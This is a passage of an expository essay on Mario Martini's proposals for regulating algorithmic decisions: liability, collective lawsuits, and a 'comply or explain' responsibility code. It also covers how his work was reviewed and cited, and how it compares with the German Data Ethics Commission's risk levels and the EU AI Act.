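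The proposal also keeps fault as the normal basis of liability. An employer that had supervised its tool properly could escape liability even if the tool had done something nobody foresaw. Martini accepts strict liability, which doesn't require fault, only for especially sensitive uses that threaten serious harm to important interests, above all life and health, such as care robots. He argues that software, unlike cars, is not dangerous in general. For these exceptional cases, he wrote in 2017 that whoever profits from software should answer for its errors even when it behaves unpredictably, and he wanted compulsory insurance so that victims would be compensated.

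vzbv goes further. It wants operators of all "relevant" systems to be strictly liable for damage that occurs when a consumer has used the system as intended. This wording suits a health app or a self-driving car better than a hiring tool, since the rejected applicant never used the tool. vzbv also asked for product liability law to cover such systems and to make proof easier.

The European Union has largely met this last request. It updated its 1985 product liability rules in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The new Directive 2024/2853, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and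 the claimant shows that it is likely. The directive is stricter than Martini's general rule in that it makes manufacturers liable without fault.

The directive covers only some kinds of harm, though. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for injuries to people but not for money they lose. Discrimination does not by itself trigger liability either. The directive would help a patient dropped by a care robot, but not the applicants in group B.

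The proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 came closer to Martini's approach. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported that by late October 2026 lawmakers were divided over whether to bring such rules back. For now, claims about discriminatory decisions still depend mainly on national law and existing equal treatment rules.

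### Collective data protection and lawsuits

A favourable burden of proof helps only people who go to court. Martini observed in 2017 that people whose rights a company has violated usually don't sue if their lives go on much as before. A lawsuit takes time and money, and its outcome is uncertain. Society often gains more from the case than the claimant does, because a judgment can end a practice that affects thousands.

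Martini treats data protection as partly a collective good, which bears on enforcement. The chapter's heading places "collective data protection" within consumer protection, and the 2017 article adds that one person's choices about data can affect others. For example, applicants who let a recruitment service analyse their messages may help train a model that later judges people who refused. By collective protection, Martini means that the state should review consent forms more strictly, not that a group owns its members' data. He considered Article 7 GDPR, which makes it harder to tie a service to unnecessary consent, a good but insufficient start.

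For the same reason, Martini would let others sue, including competitors, who have a commercial interest in stopping a rival's illegal practices. German law lets competitors send a formal warning letter demanding that the rival stop and usually pay the costs. Martini would extend this power to cover software that discriminates or otherwise violates personal rights. Because lawyers could turn such letters into a business, he suggests capping the costs they can recover. Competitors may be good at spotting suspicious prices or advertisements, but they can't see a rival's hiring decisions any better than applicants can.

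Association actions seem more promising. A consumer association can spread its costs over many cases and employ experts. Martini would allow it to challenge unlawful algorithmic decisions without waiting for a particular victim, but only if it is vetted, registered and non-profit. A state-supported arbitration board would offer individuals a cheaper way to settle smaller disputes, as one already does for public transport passengers. In 2017, he also considered letting civil courts follow up a successful discrimination claim with a general order against the practice, which would protect people who had not sued. The 2019 opinion does not include this among its proposals for legal protection.

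The law has since moved in his direction. In its Lindenapotheke judgment of October 2024 (C-21/23), the Court of Justice accepted that national law may let competitors sue over breaches of the GDPR. Germany's Federal Court of Justice has held that consumer associations can bring data protection cases without a mandate from an affected person, according to MTR Legal's *Consumer Protection Association Sues Against Data Protection Violations*. Under the Representative Actions Directive (2020/1828), approved bodies can seek compensation for consumers as well as an order to stop the unlawful practice. The directive covers breaches of the GDPR, and the AI Act amended it to cover breaches of that act too.

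This directive would probably not help the applicants in group B, because it protects people acting outside their trade or profession. Capellà i Ricart (2025), in *Fundamental Rights’ Protection in the Digital Environment*, suggests that collective actions could protect rights such as non-discrimination more widely, especially if public bodies bring them. A public body with access to the software could also avoid the evidence problem that private associations face.

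### The Algorithmic Responsibility Code

The chapter ends its regulatory proposals with about two pages on an "Algorithmic Responsibility Code with a Declaration of Conformity". Martini argued in 2017 that firms know their systems' risks better than the state does and will accept rules more readily if they help shape them. But he had little faith in purely voluntary promises, which firms often make for show. He cited the European Commission's attempts to persuade Facebook to deal properly with defamatory and racist posts as an example. In 2019 he added that many codes are vague, carry no sanctions and mostly repeat existing law.

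Martini models his solution closely on section 161 of the German Stock Corporation Act, which requires the boards of listed companies to declare every year whether they follow the recommendations of the German Corporate Governance Code and to explain any departures. This approach is known as "comply or explain". His draft clause in the 2019 opinion would require providers of sensitive software to make the same kind of annual declaration about his responsibility code and keep it permanently on their websites. A commission with members from consumer associations, civil society, software companies, public administration and research would write the code's recommendations.

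Martini adds a fine for false declarations, although section 161 itself contains no such fine. In 2017, he had also suggested a fine for missing declarations, but the draft clause mentions only incorrect ones. The clause is just an outline, but if a legislature adopted it as written, a firm might be able to avoid the fine by publishing nothing.

Under Martini's code, every firm covered by the law would have to declare whether it follows the code's recommendations, but following them would be voluntary. An employer that had never tested its hiring tool for bias would risk a fine if it claimed otherwise. But it could state openly that it does not follow the recommendation to test, give a reason and keep using the tool, because only binding law could force it to change.

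Martini expects much of the remaining enforcement to come from public pressure, since a firm caught in a false declaration would lose customers' trust. This pressure may work less well than it does in company law, where investors have money at stake, often employ people to read company reports and can sell their shares. Job applicants seldom choose an employer for its software, and they may have no other offer. Journalists and associations would have to read the declarations on their behalf.

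Article 95 of the AI Act provides for the weaker kind of code that Martini criticised. It encourages providers of systems that are not high-risk to adopt some of the high-risk requirements voluntarily, and firms that decline need not explain why. His "declaration of conformity" also differs from the document of that name in the Act, in which a provider states that a high-risk system meets binding requirements. The code of practice for general-purpose models is closer to "comply or explain". Providers of the most powerful models may refuse to sign it, but must then show the Commission another adequate way of meeting their legal duties.

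## Reviews, citations and influence outside Germany

At least three English-language journals reviewed *Algorithms and Law*. Francisco de Elizalde's two-page review in *Prometheus*, *Martin Ebers and Susana Navas (eds) Algorithms and Law* (2022), goes through the book chapter by chapter and covers Martini's in one sentence. De Elizalde names the three risks (opacity, discrimination and the concentration of market power and knowledge) and adds in brackets that Martini proposes legislative measures.

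De Elizalde's sentence describes the chapter without judging it, and its emphasis doesn't match the chapter's. According to the contents list in Ebers and Navas, Martini's regulatory proposals run from page 112 to page 134, well over half of the chapter. De Elizalde also mentions only the opacity of machine-learning systems, although Martini's abstract covers rule-based systems too.

De Elizalde thinks the first three chapters are introductory and could have formed a separate part, and he calls them "rich in appealing questions". That is his closest comment to praise for Martini, and it applies equally to the other two chapters, a technical overview of robotics and Ebers's survey of the law. The grouping makes some sense because most later chapters deal with a single field, such as liability, financial markets or copyright, while Martini's proposals apply to all of them. But anyone who relied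 on the review would expect Martini's chapter mainly to raise questions, and most of it proposes answers.

He says more about some of the other authors. He finds Susana Navas's arguments on copyright convincing, and Diana Sancho's broad interpretation of Article 22 GDPR interesting because decisions based solely on automated processing are rare in practice. Martini set out to close the same gap in coverage with new duties outside Article 22.

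De Bruyne, Wauters and colleagues (2021) reviewed the book in *Computer Law & Security Review*, under the title *'Algorithms and Law' by Martin Ebers & Susana Navas*. Abdullah (2021) reviewed it in *Law Library Journal*, an American periodical for law librarians, under the title *Book Review*. The public catalogue entries for both reviews list the whole volume as the subject and have no abstract. The reviews are therefore evidence that the book reached technology law specialists and librarians, but the entries don't indicate whether the reviewers had any opinion of Martini's chapter.

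Praise for the book as a whole is easier to find. The publisher's page for Ebers and Navas quotes Hans Micklitz of the European University Institute, who welcomes the ten contributions as dense and up to date, and Ugo Pagallo of the University of Turin, who calls the book timely. Christian Twigg-Flesner of the University of Warwick writes that it shows how complex the field has become. De Elizalde praises the authors and editors for their clarity. Publishers choose such quotations to sell books, and none of these four mentions Martini.

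### Citations

A November 2025 copy of Cambridge's page for *Regulating Algorithms* showed nine citations. Cambridge separately counts citations of the whole book, edited by Ebers and Navas. The book's page showed 17 in September 2025 and 19 by April 2026. Ebers's own chapter, which comes just before Martini's, has 25.

The chapter has nine citations after a little over five years, a modest number given that a major European law on the subject appeared in that time. This may be partly because the chapter is behind a paywall, and partly because lawyers who read German can cite Martini's much longer book instead. The true number may be higher, since such counts miss works whose publishers do not supply their references in digital form.

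The page gives the total number of citations but not the titles of the citing works. Searches for the chapter's title on the open web and in PubMed, a database of medical research, turn up no freely available work that cites it. It is therefore unclear which countries or fields the citing authors come from, and whether they adopt one of Martini's proposals, dispute one or mention him in passing.

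Citations of his German work cannot fill this gap. In *Algorithmic Governance and Governance of Algorithms*, the introduction to another collection, Cantero Gamito and Ebers (2020) cite a 2019 text by Martini in a footnote to support the point that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions miss most algorithmic decision-making. They adopt his diagnosis there, but none of his remedies. Ebers had edited the book containing the English chapter, which came out three months before the introduction. Timing may explain why he and Cantero Gamito cited the older text, since they last checked many of their web sources in April 2020, before the chapter appeared.

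### The consumer federation's position paper

A clearer example of the use of Martini's work in English is the position paper by vzbv, the consumer federation that commissioned his 2019 opinion. vzbv opened a debate on algorithmic decisions with a discussion paper in 2017 and ordered two expert reports in 2018. Martini wrote one, and Katharina Zweig and Tobias Krafft wrote the other, on transparency and how outsiders can trace a system's decisions. vzbv describes its position as the outcome of that debate and both reports.

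Several of the paper's seven demands closely resemble Martini's proposals. vzbv wants lists of applications that do or do not need regulation, as well as published impact assessments. It also wants operators to use recognised statistical methods and to show that the data they use are relevant to the decision. Because vzbv drew on two reports and on its own earlier debate, the resemblance alone does not prove that a particular demand came from Martini.

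vzbv wants to extend Article 22 GDPR to decisions based "predominantly" on automated processing, an important change that Martini had rejected. A loan applicant whose bank relies heavily on a score would then have a right to human review as well as an explanation. The seven demands also leave out his responsibility code, which a consumer organisation had little reason to campaign for because firms could openly decline to follow it.

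### The Data Ethics Commission

Related ideas reached a larger English-speaking audience through the Data Ethics Commission, which advised the German government. According to the Federal Ministry of the Interior and Community's *Data Ethics Commission*, the government appointed 16 members on 18 July 2018 and wanted recommendations and suggestions for possible legislation by autumn 2019. The members included Martini; Klaus Müller, the executive director of vzbv; Dieter Kempf, the president of the Federation of German Industries; and Paul Nemitz, an adviser at the European Commission. All 16 members produced the commission's report jointly.

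In the report, published in October 2019, the Data Ethics Commission proposed sorting algorithmic systems into five levels:

1. Systems with no potential for harm, or a negligible one, need no special rules.
2. Systems with some potential for harm may need transparency duties, a published risk assessment and checks by the authorities after the event.
3. Systems with regular or significant potential for harm may also need a licence.
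4. Systems with serious potential for harm may also need a live interface that lets the authorities monitor them at all times. Operators may have to publish the factors that influence the results and how much each one counts.
5. Systems with an untenable potential for harm face a complete or partial ban.

The commission measured potential for harm by its likelihood and severity, the same two factors in Martini's risk formula, though his opinion sorts typical uses into only three grades. Like Martini, it left the detailed test to the legislature. The German non-profit AlgorithmWatch immediately objected that thousands of systems already exist and that several might fall between categories. Meyer (2019) quotes the objection in *A.I. Regulation Is Coming Soon. Here’s What the Future May Hold*, an article for *Fortune*.

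The commission also distinguished degrees of software involvement more finely than the GDPR does. A bank employee who considers a score along with other documents when deciding on a loan makes an "algorithm-based" decision. If the employee could overrule the score but in practice has little freedom to do so, the decision is "algorithm-driven". If the software refuses the loan without anyone looking at the case, the decision is "algorithm-determined". Martini's "algorithm-based decision process" covers all three.

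The commission wanted the legislature to act against discrimination based on group characteristics that the law does not yet protect, even where this does not count as indirect discrimination. A postcode could be such a characteristic, so the proposal might help the credit applicant from Neukölln. Martini had hesitated to extend German equal treatment law that far.

| Subject | Martini's 2019 opinion | vzbv's position paper | Data Ethics Commission |
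|---|---|---|---|
| Software that prepares a human decision | New duties to inform and give reasons; Article 22 not widened | Article 22 extended to predominantly automated decisions | Flexible, risk-based rules in place of Article 22's prohibition |
| Approval before use | For public administration and for uses that could seriously harm rights or affect elections | For particularly sensitive areas, such as healthcare and self-driving vehicles | Possible from Level 3 upwards |
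| Technical help for authorities | Federal support unit | Support unit | National centre of competence |
| Association actions | Yes, for vetted non-profit bodies | Not among the seven demands | Could play a key role |
| Code of conduct | Compulsory declaration, voluntary compliance | Not among the seven demands | Compulsory declaration, binding code |

The last row contains the best evidence that Martini contributed something of his own. He proposed a "comply or explain" code in 2017, a year before the commission existed. The commission thought it worth considering a law requiring operators to sign a declaration that they were willing to comply with an "Algorithmic Accountability Code", and it named "comply or explain" as the inspiration. The idea may well have come from Martini, but any lawyer on the commission could have taken it from German company law, and the two versions differ. The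 commission's code would bind operators, unlike Martini's. The commission also wanted the body that drafts the code to be free of state influence, whereas Martini would give public administration a seat on it.

Ideas that first appear in the 2019 opinion could equally have come to Martini from the commission. He had been attending its meetings for months when he finished the opinion in May.

### How English readers received the report

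The commission issued an executive summary in English, and the International Institute of Communications' *Germany* (2020) announced a translation of the full opinion in March 2020. Both were free, unlike Martini's chapter. Meyer told *Fortune*'s readers to look to Berlin to see how global regulation might develop, and noted that German privacy rules had contributed to the GDPR.

Eline Chivot of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that usually opposes heavy regulation of technology firms, told Meyer that businesses would take the recommendations as a warning that they adopted AI "at their own peril". Marit Hansen, a data protection commissioner and a member of the commission, replied that regulation also helps companies, because they know which guarantees to demand from their suppliers.

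The law firm Linklaters considered the five levels one of the most structured proposals to date, but doubted that regulators would learn much from reading code that is complex, secret and frequently updated. A regulator could instead run a system on very large sets of test cases. To look for discriminatory prices, for example, it might try millions of combinations of location, purchase history and operating system. Martini's proposed interface for inspectors would allow such tests.

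Linklaters also wondered how prior approval would work for algorithms that keep changing. Like Martini, the commission combined approval with later checks. But it arranged its instruments by level of harm, while Martini's chapter arranges them by when they apply, so English readers did not learn of his arrangement through the commission's work. Neither Meyer nor Linklaters mentions him.

### Evidence of influence on the AI Act

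Evidence connecting Martini with the AI Act could be a citation in the Act's preparatory documents, wording distinctive enough to suggest borrowing, or testimony from someone who took part in preparing it.

The European Commission cited the German Data Ethics Commission in its February 2020 White Paper on artificial intelligence. It described the five levels in one sentence, next to a Danish data ethics seal and a Maltese certification scheme, and used all three to argue that the single market could fragment if each country made its own rules. It therefore used the German report as a reason to have European rules, which is a weaker form of influence than serving as a model for them. The passage does not name Martini.

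The White Paper's proposal was also simpler than the German scheme. Cantero Gamito and Ebers explain that it reserved new binding rules for "high-risk" systems and offered the rest a voluntary label. They found the definition of high risk rather vague. The European Commission did not simply adopt the German levels at the start, but the AI Act later came closer to them by adding outright bans and separate transparency duties.

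The consumer group vzbv took up the German Data Ethics Commission's call for an EU regulation on algorithmic systems and urged the European legislature to adopt one, along with rules on profiling, logging and published impact assessments. It again asked for a wider Article 22, although the commission had preferred to replace the article's prohibition with a more flexible rule. vzbv credits these demands to the commission's report and does not mention Martini.

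The Act's wording offers little evidence of a link to Martini's paper. The idea of graded risk is too common to trace to one source, and the Act's general provision on codes of conduct omits the compulsory declaration, Martini's most distinctive proposal.

Paul Nemitz would be an obvious person to ask, since he worked for the European Commission while he sat on Germany's Data Ethics Commission with Martini. His two roles show that ideas could have passed from the German commission to the European one, but not which ideas did. Ideas also reached the European Commission by other routes. Cantero Gamito and Ebers trace the White Paper mainly to European preparatory work, including guidelines from an expert group the European Commission had set up. The European Parliament had called for rules on robotics in February 2017, and Chancellor Angela Merkel asked for an AI law comparable to the GDPR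 in June 2019, four months before the Data Ethics Commission reported.

To credit Martini personally with influencing the AI Act, a historian would need more specific evidence, such as a reference to his work in the impact assessment that accompanied the European Commission's 2021 proposal or in the study that supported it.
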